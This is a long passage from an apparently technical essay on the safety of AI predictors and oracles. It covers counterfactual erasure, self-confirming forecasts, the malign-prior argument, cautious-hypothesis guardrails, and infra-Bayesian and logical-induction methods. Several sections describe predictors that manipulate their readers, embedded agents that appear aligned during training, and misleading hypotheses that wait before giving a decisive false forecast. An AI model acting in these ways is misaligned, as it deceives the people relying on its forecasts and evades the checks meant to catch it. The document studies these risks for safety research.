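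Real developers would do better than this by starting from a system already trained on historical data. The relevant w is then the weight on the truth after that training. If the training had raised this weight to 1/1000, the ceiling would be about 690 nats.

Learning theorists have studied similar problems, which they call label-efficient prediction. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) considers a learner that chooses among n actions in each of T rounds and gets feedback in at most k of them, chosen at random. Its regret is at most 2T√(2 ln n / k), even if an adversary picks the losses, each between 0 and 1. With 2^100 actions, a million rounds and 10,000 labels, the bound allows an average loss about 0.24 above that of the best action. The bound for the oracle is much tighter because it relies on log loss, under which a mixture's total regret has a fixed upper bound,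 however many labels it receives.

### The same division without a true hypothesis

The second assumption is the grain-of-truth condition, and a real oracle may well fail it. Without it, the same argument works for regret. Choose any hypothesis ν in the class before the first question. On the erased questions, the oracle's total log loss can't exceed that of ν by more than ln(1/w(ν)), whatever the outcomes are. The device picks those questions at random, so the expected difference over all questions is 1/e times as large:

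E[total loss of the oracle − total loss of ν] ≤ ln(1/w(ν))/e.

Both totals score each forecast against what would have happened if nobody had read the answer. If ν has a prior weight of 2^(−100) and the device erases 1 per cent of the answers, the oracle again falls behind ν by at most about 6,930 nats. This bound now holds even if every hypothesis is false. It also holds when the oracle's later answers or a rival's oracle affect the outcome.

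That generality limits what the bound is good for. The two funds' oracles each forecast a profit of 10.4 and have almost no regret. In the episodes that count, investors have read the other oracle's forecast, which makes each forecast very nearly right. The operators therefore can't tell from low regret that they are no longer getting the answer they wanted, which was 6.

### Good averages and single answers

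If the oracle's hypothesis class contains the truth, its average error becomes small over enough questions. Otherwise, its average loss becomes no worse than that of the best hypotheses in the class. These average guarantees may be enough for a fund that makes thousands of small bets.

The bound is much less useful when one answer matters more than all the others. A forecast that is ten percentage points off has a divergence of at least 0.02 nats, so a total of 6,930 nats allows nearly 350,000 such forecasts, on any of the questions. Suppose people ask about one of the 100 companies only once and about the rest a million times. The average error may be below 0.007 nats, but the oracle's forecast for that one company is still a guess.

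The operators could erase answers to important questions more often. If question t has its own erasure rate e_t, the same argument gives Σ e_t E[d_t] ≤ ln(1/w), so the bound on error is tighter for questions with a higher rate. With a rate of one half, the total expected error on the important questions would be at most 139 nats, but people would go without half of the answers they needed most.

Selecting which questions to label might reduce the accuracy lost by using fewer labels. In simulations with 225 forecasting rules and 50,000 rounds, *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) found that a forecaster that selected when to receive a label had only slightly more regret than one that received every label. Selective labeling is risky for a safety design, however. If labels mostly go to questions on which the oracle is uncertain, nobody checks its confident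 wrong answers, and the training cases no longer resemble those in which people use the answers.

Bengio and colleagues exclude from their safety argument harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. An oracle with ten labels for a thousand questions could easily make such mistakes, and erasing its answers does not protect against them.

### Answers the oracle never saw in training

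Some critics argue that erasure can't hide self-confirming predictions from a capable system. Its training might include no example of a published forecast affecting a bank, but it could still work out from general knowledge that depositors read forecasts and that announcing a 90 per cent chance of a run would make that the true chance. This seems right, because a good predictor of human behaviour ought to know how depositors would react.

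The usual reply is that an oracle can know about a self-confirming answer without being trained to give it, and that training only on unread answers never rewards a forecast for making itself come true. Suppose the true chance of a run in an erased episode is 40 per cent. Compared with a forecast of 40 per cent, the expected log loss is 0.75 nats higher for a forecast of 90 per cent and 0.31 nats higher for a forecast of 10 per cent. The oracle also can't give the honest forecast only in erased episodes, because it answers before the device acts.

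This correction needs relatively few labels. A network might have generalised from historical data by forecasting the world without its answer, which gives a probability of 40 per cent, or the world with its answer published, which gives 10 per cent. At 0.31 nats per label, about 15 labels from similar banks provide evidence of a hundred to one for the first kind of generalisation. With an erasure rate of 1 per cent, collecting those labels takes about 1,500 questions.

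The reply works only if nobody reads the training answers. Developers who find erasure too expensive might also train on published answers, but treat each outcome as fixed when they compute the adjustment, so that the network gets no credit for influencing it. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson) finds that this still produces self-confirming forecasts. The bank's forecast would again drift to 10 or 90 per cent, depending on where it began.

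Even with proper erasure, the correction works only for kinds of question that come up often enough to get labels. For other kinds, the answers depend on which policy the network learned from historical data, and Rubi and Johannes describe two that do equally well on such data. One reports the network's honest estimates. The other gives whatever answer maximises the expected score, so if forecasts of 30 and 80 per cent would both be self-confirming, it would forecast 80, because a more lopsided outcome is easier to predict. Rubi and Johannes consider it plausible, but not guaranteed, that the network would tend to learn the honest policy, because it is simpler. Both policies need the estimates, but the second also needs a further calculation that brings no benefit in training.

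## Hypotheses that contain agents of their own

Even if a network reports its estimates accurately, those estimates depend on the hypotheses behind them. Most false hypotheses are wrong by accident, but a class that contains every program includes some that simulate whole worlds, whose inhabitants might produce misleading forecasts on purpose. Paul Christiano described this possibility in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* The universal prior is another name for Solomonoff's M. Later writers call his reasoning the malign-prior argument.

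### How a simulated civilisation could influence a forecast

Suppose people feed a camera's output to a predictor that uses M, and rely on its forecasts for important decisions. Christiano's argument then has five steps:

1. Some very short programs produce rich worlds. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a few fixed rules.
2. Intelligent life evolves in some of these worlds, and eventually a civilisation controls most of what happens there.
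3. Each program prints a record of some part of its world, such as the state of one cell at regular intervals. A civilisation that understands its own physics can work out which parts a short program would probably record, and take control of them.
4. The civilisation has a reason to do so, because people in other worlds who use M will act on the record.
5. It therefore simulates worlds like ours and makes the record match what the camera sees, which gains it weight. When an important decision comes up, it changes the record to get the decision it wants.

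Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives the example of a civilisation that wants us to write and run a program serving its aims. Xu estimates that it might take only 16 bytes to specify the rules of the Game of Life, a starting pattern from which life could evolve, and an instruction for what to record, though he allows for up to 1,000.

Xu argues that a program can forecast well and then turn misleading without anyone writing the change into it. The program contains only a world's laws and starting conditions, and that world's inhabitants decide to mislead. On this argument, the change does not have to make the program longer and so reduce its starting weight.

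For the argument to work, the civilisation's program also needs at least about as much weight as the true hypothesis. The true hypothesis has to describe our universe and then single out one camera from all the stars and dust clouds that a program could record instead. The civilisation considers only records used in important decisions, so it needs fewer bits to single out the camera. There are many versions of M, because a program's length depends on the programming language. Xu guesses that between one world in a million and one in a billion uses a version that favours the civilisation's own world, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring all other worlds and decisions would save 30 to 40 bits. But even a 16-byte world takes 128 bits to describe, so most of the advantage would have to come from ignoring the stars and dust clouds. Xu's very rough estimate is that singling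 out such a decision takes at least a megabyte, which would leave plenty of room for savings.

The civilisation could use real planets instead of simulations. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017), Jessica Taylor imagines aliens who build planets like Earth as "zoos" and use microscopic robots to intervene at chosen moments. Wei Dai lists this possibility, which he calls "benign induction", among the problems that *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* leaves open. An oracle might conclude that it is probably in a zoo or a simulation whose keepers will change its training label at a particular moment. It would then forecast the label the keepers want. An oracle on the real Earth would give the same answer because it would have seen the same data.

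### Two false forecasts

Suppose the misleading hypothesis starts with 1,024 times the weight of the true one because its program is ten bits shorter. As long as the two give the same forecasts, the ratio stays at 1,024. Then an event occurs to which the true hypothesis gave a probability of 1 and the misleading one gave 1/1,024. Bayes' rule divides the ratio by 1,024, so the two weights become equal. A second such error leaves the misleading hypothesis with 1/1,024 of the true one's weight.

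If the class contains only these two hypotheses, the mixture's forecasts are as follows.

| False forecast | Weight of misleading to true beforehand | Mixture's probability for what happens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,024 to 1 | 0.2% | 6.24 nats |
| Second | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.69 nats |
| Third | 1 to 1,024 | 99.9% | 0.001 nats |

The losses add up to 6.93 nats, the usual upper bound on total loss when the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/1,025. A grain of truth therefore limits how often the civilisation can deceive the predictor, and a larger prior advantage doesn't help it much. If the misleading hypothesis were 30 bits shorter than the true one, its prior weight would be about a billion times larger, but three such forecasts would still bring the two weights level.

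But the first false forecast causes nearly all the harm. If the event is a disaster that a guardrail should have predicted, the guardrail gives it a probability of 0.2 per cent and allows the action. Over a million forecasts, this failure raises the average loss by only about 0.000006 nats. Because the civilisation chooses when to mislead, its error always falls on an important question, whereas an accidental error of the same size would do so about one time in a thousand, based on Xu's guess about how many decisions are important.

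Two commenters disagreed about this in the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) by Cole Wyeth, who also led the work on reflective oracles and unknown games. One relied on the bound on total error, which also holds for a computable version of M restricted to programs of limited length and running time. The other replied that a program with its own goals can also have a very low average error and can wait indefinitely before making a false forecast. He offered perhaps $400 for a post showing that the bound rules such programs out. Both are right about the mathematics, but a bound on total error does not rule out a false forecast on a decision that people make only once.

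The misleading hypothesis can make some false forecasts without losing weight. If a guardrail overstates the danger of a harmless action and blocks it, nobody sees what would have happened, so the hypothesis keeps its weight and can cause the same error again. If the hypothesis understates a danger, it loses weight when harm follows but gains weight when none does. Suppose the true probability of harm is 50 per cent and the misleading hypothesis gives 0.1 per cent. Half the time no harm follows, and its weight relative to the true hypothesis then almost doubles.

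### When the honest rival is only an approximation

If the true hypothesis is missing, the misleading one has to compete with honest approximations. Suppose it forecasts as well as the truth except when the civilisation decides otherwise, while the best honest approximation loses an extra c nats a day. After n days and k false forecasts, the average log-odds in favour of the misleading hypothesis are

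ln 1,024 + cn − k ln 1,024.

With c = 0.01, the honest approximation falls another 6.93 nats behind every 693 days. The misleading hypothesis loses the same amount with each false forecast, so the civilisation can mislead the predictor about once every two years forever without the hypothesis losing its lead.

An approximation whose errors die out as it learns is a much better substitute than one whose errors continue at a steady rate. If its total extra loss never exceeds B nats, it gives the same protection as a true hypothesis with e^(−B) times its weight. For example, Laplace's rule for learning a coin's bias loses at most about 13.8 nats more than the true bias over the first million days, so using it instead would allow the civilisation at most about two extra false forecasts in that period.

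A review in the comments on Xu's post explains why the misleading hypothesis might forecast better than its rivals. The reviewer imagines someone who wakes up without memories in a world whose wizards have summoned her to save it. She wonders why she sees through the saviour's eyes and not a milkmaid's. A simulation that focuses on the saviour would explain this, which the laws of that world don't. In the same way, a predictor whose hypotheses directly describe its own observations would favour a hypothesis that explains why it sees this camera and no other. The reviewer thinks any sufficiently powerful AI of this kind is at risk if it prefers simple explanations, whether or not it uses M. This account depends on the AI having no exactly true hypothesis, because the AI is reasoning about worlds it can't simulate exactly. David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case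 of a simpler argument* (2024) also holds that a more general argument can replace the part about Solomonoff induction.

### What erasure does to a misleading hypothesis

Erasure removes a counterfactual oracle's incentive to manipulate people, but it doesn't change the prior. A hypothesis in which a civilisation controls what happens in erased episodes keeps whatever weight it had.

Erasure also slows the correction, for the same reason that it raises the bound on the oracle's total error. Suppose the misleading hypothesis starts with 1,024 times the weight of the accurate one and gives a false forecast on every important question, and the device erases 1 per cent of the answers. On average, people read 99 answers that give the actual outcome a probability of 0.2 per cent before a label makes the two weights equal. They then read another 99 that give it a probability of 50 per cent before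 a second label shifts nearly all the weight to the accurate hypothesis.

If an important question comes up only once, there is a 99% chance that people read the false answer and the oracle gets no label. In the other 1% of cases, the misleading hypothesis loses weight for the false answer, but nobody acts on it. So the hypothesis never loses weight for the answers that influence people. The operators can compare a published answer with what happened afterwards, but a mismatch is only weak evidence that the answer was false, because the answer was about a world in which nobody read it.

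In another problem on Wei Dai's list, the misleading forecast comes from the true hypothesis. A hostile AI system or government on the real Earth might gain control of the oracle's training labels. An oracle that correctly foresees this will forecast whatever the hostile party will record, which may help that party at the users' expense. A grain of truth doesn't help here, because the oracle is already right about the label, but recording the outcomes securely would help.

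### Whether the civilisation could predict the predictor

The blogger nostalgebraist objected in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024) that no program can compute M, so a civilisation inside a program can't simulate anybody who uses it. The civilisation can simulate people who use a computable substitute, but a practical substitute would favour fast programs. A program that simulates a universe for long enough that life evolves and simulates other universes is extremely slow, so a practical substitute would give it little weight. The civilisation could therefore influence M but couldn't work out what influence it wanted, and it couldn't influence the practical predictors that it was able to understand.

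The civilisation faces the grain-of-truth problem too. To mislead the predictor, it has to predict how the predictor will be used, but the predictor's hypotheses include the civilisation. If each simulates the other exactly, the simulation never reaches the present.

Commenters replied that the civilisation doesn't need an exact simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess whom the officials will trust without running a copy of the government. Chess programs plan against opponents who plan against them, and can do well even if they assume that moves deep in the search are random. One commenter also pointed to reflective oracles, which allow consistent answers about programs that refer to each other. Another objected that if the civilisation's message depends on the oracle's answer about that message, the only consistent message may be random noise, as with the program that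 does the opposite of its forecast. Nostalgebraist worried that small errors could grow as each level of simulation approximates the next. After the exchange, the argument still lacked a worked-out model of a civilisation that is less powerful than the predictor but can steer it.

Penalising slow programs, as the speed prior does, might reduce the danger, but Taylor doubts that it would be enough, because a short, fast program could reason abstractly about the probability that Earth is in a zoo without simulating the zoo. A commenter asked how such a program could predict what the keepers would do without simulating them.

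A commenter on Wyeth's post points out that a strict limit on running time usually excludes our own universe too, because simulating physics exactly takes far too long. The limit would therefore remove the true hypothesis along with the civilisation's, leaving only approximations. Another commenter was content with this, because most of science already consists of approximations that work well.

### Doubts about the civilisation's weight

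LessWrong's index *Malign Prior Arguments*, last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts on the subject since 2018, the newest by Wyeth. Wyeth had rejected the argument but came to think it has no obvious logical flaw. M treats the predictor as outside the world, so it assigns a low probability to the predictor's data coming from a sensor attached to a computer. Those data can be more probable under a hypothesis that describes a world whose inhabitants deliberately simulate decision-makers.

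He nevertheless lists many conditions that such a world would have to meet. It must be simple, life must evolve there fairly quickly, and its inhabitants must have enormous computing power and care a great deal about influencing other worlds. They may also have to coordinate with rival civilisations that are trying to influence the same decisions. Xu considers whether the rivals might cancel each other out, and replies that the simplest world may have far more weight than the rest, or that the rivals could agree to take turns at random.

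Wei Dai suggested that a civilisation could increase its weight by running a trillion simulations of our world. Wyeth denies that this multiplies its weight by a trillion. A program that records one particular simulation out of a trillion needs about 40 extra bits to specify which one, and those bits divide the program's weight by about a trillion, cancelling the gain.

Critics also point out that the inhabitants of a simulated world can't observe which part of it the program records. Xu answers that they can control many likely parts at once. The true hypothesis might also match their shortcut. A commenter on Taylor's post suggests letting hypotheses refer to the predictor's own code without adding much to their length, so that "the place where this code is running" becomes a short description of where the data come from. This would make it easier for the true hypothesis to start with a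 weight comparable to the misleading one's, and each false forecast that someone checks would then count against the misleading one.

Wyeth's guess is that M probably isn't malign in practice, and he isn't sure that the question matters for AI safety at all.

### Trained networks

Christiano argues in *Better priors as a safety problem* that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a prior, even though developers don't assign weights to every program. He argues that this prior is in some sense "wrong" and that the mismatch is a safety problem. Taylor thinks the original argument also applies to sufficiently large convolutional networks, which can simulate the Game of Life because they apply the same parameters repeatedly. She also reports Christiano's view that a network that never reuses its parameters is probably safe, since training would have to set separate parameters for each step of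 a simulated civilisation's history.

A commenter on nostalgebraist's post thinks the argument applies only to designs with a separate module that works out which world the system is most likely to be in and then acts blindly on the answer. He thinks a language model further trained with reinforcement learning could recognise and reject misleading hypotheses, as people do. This seems plausible for a system that can reason about the argument, but it assumes the misleading hypothesis hasn't already distorted the system's reasoning.

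*Embedded Agency* describes a broader danger that doesn't depend on other universes. Any search through a space rich enough to contain agents may find one that performs well but has goals of its own, and that agent would have a reason to appear aligned during the search. A network could contain something like this if it were easier to find in training than an equally accurate honest predictor. The writers in this debate offer estimates and thought experiments about how likely that is, but no measurements on trained networks.

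For a network, the protection in the 1,024-to-1 example also depends on further training. If developers freeze the parameters before the first false forecast, later errors do not change them, and a second false forecast can do as much damage as the first.

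## Proposals that assume a true hypothesis and methods that drop the assumption

A guardrail that averages its hypotheses may allow a disaster that one of them predicts with certainty, because that hypothesis may have very little weight even if it is true. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging each action by a more cautious hypothesis instead. Using the most pessimistic hypothesis is safe, but a class that contains every program includes hypotheses under which every action ends in disaster, so the guardrail would block everything. It therefore needs a hypothesis that is both cautious and plausible, and the proof that this works requires the true hypothesis to have positive prior weight.

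### Choosing a cautious but plausible hypothesis

Suppose an AI agent proposes an action, and the guardrail has four hypotheses about what will happen.

| Hypothesis | Current weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| B | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| C | 9% | 40% | 3.6% |
| D | 1% | 100% | 1.0% |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the last column, 6.7 per cent. If the developers allow any action with a risk below 10 per cent, an averaging guardrail lets this action through.

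The paper's simpler method picks the hypothesis with the largest product, here C, and uses its harm probability of 40 per cent. This method suits observations that are independent and come from a single unchanging source. In that case the weight of the true hypothesis μ approaches one, so from some point on μ outweighs every other hypothesis. Write h for a hypothesis's probability of harm, w for its current weight and κ for the hypothesis with the largest product. Then

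w(μ) h(κ) ≥ w(κ) h(κ) ≥ w(μ) h(μ).

The left inequality holds because μ has the largest weight, and the right one because κ has the largest product. Dividing by w(μ) gives h(κ) ≥ h(μ), so the guardrail's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. If D is the true hypothesis, 40 per cent is too low. The theorem implies that such underestimates stop after finitely many observations but doesn't give that number.

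Data about a learning agent aren't independent, because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns. The weight of the true hypothesis, w(μ), may then never approach one, but it is unlikely to fall far. Its reciprocal, 1/w(μ), never rises on average from one observation to the next. The paper compares this reciprocal to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 1 per cent chance of ever rising a hundredfold, somebody could buy the share, sell it after that rise and profit on average. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior weight.

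The guardrail can use this fact to draw up a shortlist. It sorts the hypotheses from most to least probable and keeps each one that has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and everything above it. Then it reports the highest harm probability on the shortlist. In the table, C has 9 of the top 99 percentage points, or about 9 per cent, and D has 1 of 100. With α = 5 per cent the guardrail drops D and reports 40 per cent, and with α = 0.5 per cent it keeps D and reports 100. The paper proves that if

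α < δ × (prior weight of the truth),

then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the truth stays on the shortlist forever. The guardrail then never underestimates the harm from any action at any time.

This guarantee covers the first time something goes wrong, which a ceiling on total loss doesn't. In the earlier bus example, the hypothesis that a punctual bus will be late from day 10,001 onwards has a weight of 0.001. The mixture gives a late bus on that day a probability of 0.1 per cent, whereas a shortlist with any α below 0.001 gives 100 per cent. Likewise, a misleading hypothesis with 1,024 times the weight of the true one can't hide a danger if α is small enough to keep the true one on the list, though it can still raise false alarms.

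### The cost of a small prior weight

Developers can't tell how small α has to be, because they don't know the prior weight of the truth. If the weight is 1/1000 and they want a 99 per cent guarantee, α must be below 1/100,000. An inequality in the paper then allows up to 69,000 hypotheses on the shortlist, even if the most probable one has half the weight. With a prior weight of 2^(−100), the same guarantee requires α below about 1 in 10^32. The ceiling on total loss depends only on the logarithm of the prior weight, but α has to shrink in proportion to the weight. Enlarging the class makes it more likely to contain the truth but leaves less weight for each hypothesis, so the guardrail needs a longer shortlist and blocks more harmless actions.

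If the truth has no weight, no α meets the condition. Bengio and colleagues point out that a version of the result for independent data still holds if the hypotheses closest to the truth take its place. But this version bounds the harm that those hypotheses predict, not the harm that will occur. In the bus example, the closest hypothesis put the chance of a breakdown at one in a million when the real figure was one in a thousand. The rival hypothesis with the correct figure falls behind it by about 0.004 nats a day, so after 10,000 days the rival's relative weight is roughly 1 in 10^17. Any practical shortlist would omit the rival, and even this cautious guardrail would put the chance of a breakdown at one in a million.

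### A test with exploding levers

The paper tests its guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has a known pattern of ten zeros and ones, and the machine has a hidden pattern of the same kind. A lever's average reward is the number of positions in which both patterns have a one, and individual rewards vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. There are 1,024 possible hidden patterns, all equally likely at the start. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls, and it ends early if a reward exceeds a threshold and the machine explodes. The threshold is set near the average reward one would expect from the best lever. The levers with the highest average rewards are therefore the most dangerous, and the agent prefers levers that it expects to give high rewards.

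Over 10,000 episodes per setting, the results depended heavily on α:

- With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward.
- With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent.
- In between, it performed much like a guardrail that simply averages the hypotheses, and was sometimes worse on both explosions and reward.

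The true hypothesis had a prior weight of 1/1,024 here, so a 99 per cent guarantee requires an α below about 1/102,400. The theorem gives no guarantee if α is above 1/1,024. The guardrail overestimated the risk far more often than the theorem requires, but mostly for the safer actions. For actions with a 50 per cent chance of an explosion, it usually underestimated the risk when α was large.

Even a guardrail given the hidden pattern did badly when it allowed any action with a risk of up to 10 per cent, because this limited the risk of each action but not the total. Twenty-five actions at that limit have a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one explosion.

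The simulation avoids most of the problems that the paper leaves open. With 1,024 hypotheses, a computer can calculate every weight, but with a realistic class it would have to estimate the weights and search for a cautious hypothesis each time the agent proposed an action. A neural network could do both approximately, but the agent might learn to find actions whose danger the network misses. The paper also gives no limit on how often the guardrail blocks harmless actions, and no finished method for turning an ordinary-language description of harm into something a program can assign a probability to.

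Records of past harm may fit two hypotheses, one that predicts when harm happens and another that predicts when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, no data can separate the two, and a shortlist with a small enough α keeps both. If the first hypothesis counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. But if an attempt succeeds, the false records count as evidence against the first hypothesis, even though it was right.

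### How Scientist AI treats the assumption

In their 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues concentrated on keeping the system from becoming an agent. The 2026 theory paper formalizes the assumption of a true hypothesis by requiring the class of models to contain at least one correct causal model of the world. Every model in the class gets some prior weight, and models with shorter descriptions get more. Bengio and colleagues argue that requiring a correct model is reasonable because models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which is enough to express every known scientific theory.

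The correct model has to describe a world that contains the predictor, but it doesn't have to describe how the predictor arrived at its published answers, because the paper treats those answers as imposed from outside.

A more general argument also supports the requirement. The training target is the exact posterior over all these models, which no program can compute, but the system that people use is an ordinary program, and so are its rivals. If the rest of the world is also computable, the class contains the true environment even when that environment is full of trained predictors.

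The difficulty then reappears in the trained network, which can't learn to predict an opponent that contradicts its forecasts, although the exact posterior would. The paper's argument for accuracy assumes that, with enough computing power, the network comes close to the exact posterior on nearly all the questions people ask. It leaves measuring the remaining error to later work. The assumption is least secure for questions about systems as complex as the network itself.

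The guardrail in the 2026 paper also differs from the earlier one. It averages over the posterior to estimate the probability of harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it, then compares the two. With the four hypotheses in the table, it would use a probability of harm of 6.7 per cent rather than 40. To compensate for this difference, the paper relies on safety margins and on withholding answers when the error may be large.

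A separate condition requires the guardrail to keep the total risk acceptable when it uses the exact posterior. Limiting the risk of each answer doesn't guarantee this. If every answer adds 0.01 to the log-odds of a disaster and the effects add up, 1,000 answers raise its probability from one in a million to about 2 per cent. According to the paper, developers must check or assume this condition for each deployment.

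For a mental-health chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, its guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If each misjudgement had a probability of 1 in 100 and all were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). The paper offers this calculation only as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. But if no hypothesis in the class describes how such replies affect vulnerable people, that gap alone can cause all 10,000 errors. The resulting predictor wouldn't qualify as dangerous under the theorem, which measures danger by the posterior.

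Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by training many networks and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. The test could refute the claim by finding many, but couldn't prove it even if it found none. No full-scale system exists yet. According to an interview Rob Wiblin recorded with Bengio in April 2026, LawZero, which Bengio founded to develop the approach, had raised about $35 million, while a frontier model would cost billions. Bengio also described a way to turn the predictor into an agent, by using it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Such an agent would depend on forecasts about untried actions, for which the prior matters most.

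### An imitator that asks for help

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda use the same kind of shortlist in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), but their hypotheses describe a person, not the whole world. Their system tries to act as a human demonstrator would and can hand any decision back to the demonstrator.

Suppose the system is learning to drive and has two hypotheses on its shortlist. In the current situation, the demonstrator brakes with probability 90 per cent under one and 20 per cent under the other. The system takes each action with the lowest probability that either hypothesis assigns to it, so it brakes with probability 20 per cent and drives on with probability 10 per cent. The remaining 70 per cent of the time, it asks the demonstrator to decide and learns from her choice. It wouldn't ask at all if the hypotheses agreed exactly, and it would always ask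 if one made braking certain and the other made driving on certain.

As long as the true hypothesis is on the shortlist, the system never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it never does anything she would never do. Requests for help change the total probability of an action, because she sometimes chooses it herself when asked. If she drives on 10 per cent of the time, and the car drives on by itself with probability 0.1 and asks her with probability 0.7, the total is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 17 per cent. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests become rare over time, and they bound the probability of any event that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had acted throughout.

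The theorem assumes nothing about the environment, which may contain other learners and never has to return to an earlier state. It assumes that the class contains a correct description of the demonstrator, including how she reacts to the imitator. This is much weaker than assuming a correct model of the world. But if the assumption is false, the hypotheses on the shortlist may all agree on a choice she would never make, and the system will make that choice without asking her. Exact calculation is impossible if the class contains every program, so a real imitator would need a smaller class or an approximation.

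The system is also only as safe as the person it copies. There may be no suitable demonstrator for a guardrail that has to judge plans no human would think of.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

One open problem in the 2024 guardrail paper is to derive bounds from partial explanations, which might remove the need for a correct model of everything. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy had already proposed incomplete models of this kind, partly as a response to the grain-of-truth problem. An incomplete model imposes constraints but, unlike an ordinary hypothesis, gives no probabilities for what they leave open. Mathematically, it is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and it includes every average of its members.

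For example, suppose Ann and Ben play matching pennies, and Ann wins when the coins match. Ben shows heads in every odd round. In every even round he runs a copy of Ann's program and shows the side that she is less likely to show. If Ann is a Bayesian who always shows the side she thinks more likely, she loses every even round and wins at most half of all rounds. An incomplete model could specify only that Ben shows heads in odd rounds, without describing Ann's program. With this model, Ann can show heads in odd rounds and flip a fair coin in even ones. She then wins three quarters of the rounds on average, whatever Ben does in the even ones, provided he can't see her coin before he moves.

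An agent with an incomplete model can't maximise its expected payoff, because the model doesn't determine one. Kosoy's original rule was minimax regret, where regret means the payoff lost by not knowing the true distribution. For each strategy s, the agent finds the largest regret that the model Φ allows, and it picks the strategy for which this is smallest:

minimise over s the maximum over μ in Φ of (best payoff under μ − payoff of s under μ).

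In the even rounds this rule also tells Ann to flip a fair coin.

Judging options only by their worst payoff could stop an agent from learning. Suppose a familiar option pays 1 and an untried one pays either 0 or 10, and the agent has no probabilities for the two outcomes. An agent using the worst-case rule always chooses the familiar option. An agent using minimax regret chooses the untried one 90 per cent of the time, which limits its expected regret to 0.9 in both cases. But it has to fix its whole plan in advance. If it applied minimax regret afresh after each observation, it might abandon a plan that the rule had recommended at the start.

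Starting in 2020, Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed these ideas into a theory called infra-Bayesianism. It again uses worst cases, but takes a separate one for each hypothesis. The agent gives prior weights to many incomplete hypotheses, finds each policy's lowest expected payoff under each hypothesis, and chooses the policy with the highest weighted average of these payoffs. If one hypothesis with enough weight implies that the untried option has a payoff of 10, a patient agent has a reason to try that option. When the agent updates, it also tracks the payoff its policy would have received if the observations had been different, which keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan.

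The grain-of-truth condition becomes much weaker, because the true environment only has to satisfy the constraints of some hypothesis with positive weight. The rest of its behaviour can be uncomputable or depend on the agent. In *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017), Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions come to satisfy every model on the list that the true environment satisfies. The convergence is weaker than in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. For agents, the usual aim is to show that a patient agent eventually earns at least what it could have guaranteed if it had known the constraint from the start, which for Ann is three quarters of the rounds. Such results hold only for classes of hypotheses that an agent can learn without making irreversible mistakes.

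Computation is a major obstacle. An agent has to plan against the worst behaviour each hypothesis allows, and even thirty rounds of matching pennies have about 10^18 possible histories. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) provides an algorithm with a regret bound for a restricted family of problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses between options. No comparable method exists for a class as broad as all programs.

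A guardrail of this kind would use the highest probability of harm that its constraints allow. That would protect people from harm the constraints don't rule out, but if the constraints were vague, the guardrail would block nearly everything. A false constraint would still be dangerous, because it could rule out a real harm and make the highest allowed probability too low.

### A market that no efficient trader can exploit

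Scott Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) drop the list of hypotheses altogether in *Logical Induction*. They ask how a program should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't had time to check, such as whether a slow program will print 1. Ordinary probability theory doesn't cover this case, because it requires every provable claim to have probability one from the start.

"Logical Induction" treats the probabilities of claims as market prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 per cent. Each day the market sets prices, traders place orders, and a separate process may prove or disprove some of the claims. A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell in time polynomial in the number of days so far. It exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below a fixed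 amount. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader can exploit it.

Suppose a new claim appears every day, all of the claims are true, and a simple rule can identify them long before anyone proves them. If the market kept pricing them at 50 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for it to pay out, and buy more with the profit, so its winnings would grow without limit. The prices of new claims must therefore approach $1, even if each proof takes far longer than a day.

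Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion. It combines the orders of all possible traders, gives each a limited budget, and searches for prices at which the combined orders can gain almost nothing, no matter what turns out to be true. The traders' orders must change continuously as prices change, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The existence of reflective oracles also follows from a fixed-point theorem, but here approximate prices are good enough, so the program always finds them in finite time.

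This continuity helps with claims about the market itself, such as "today's price for this claim is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the claim is true and its shares are too cheap; otherwise it is false and they are too expensive. The prices of such claims approach 50 cents as the days pass. A trader that bought at 49.999 cents and sold at 50.001 could profit from the small remaining error, but a continuous trader can't switch so sharply.

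Like any computable predictor, the market loses at least 0.69 nats per symbol against Putnam's opponent. But its prices for the two symbols settle near 50 cents each, which correctly shows that it can't predict them.

The criterion also rules out some errors that a misspecified Bayesian can make forever:

| Persistent error | How a trader would profit |
|---|---|
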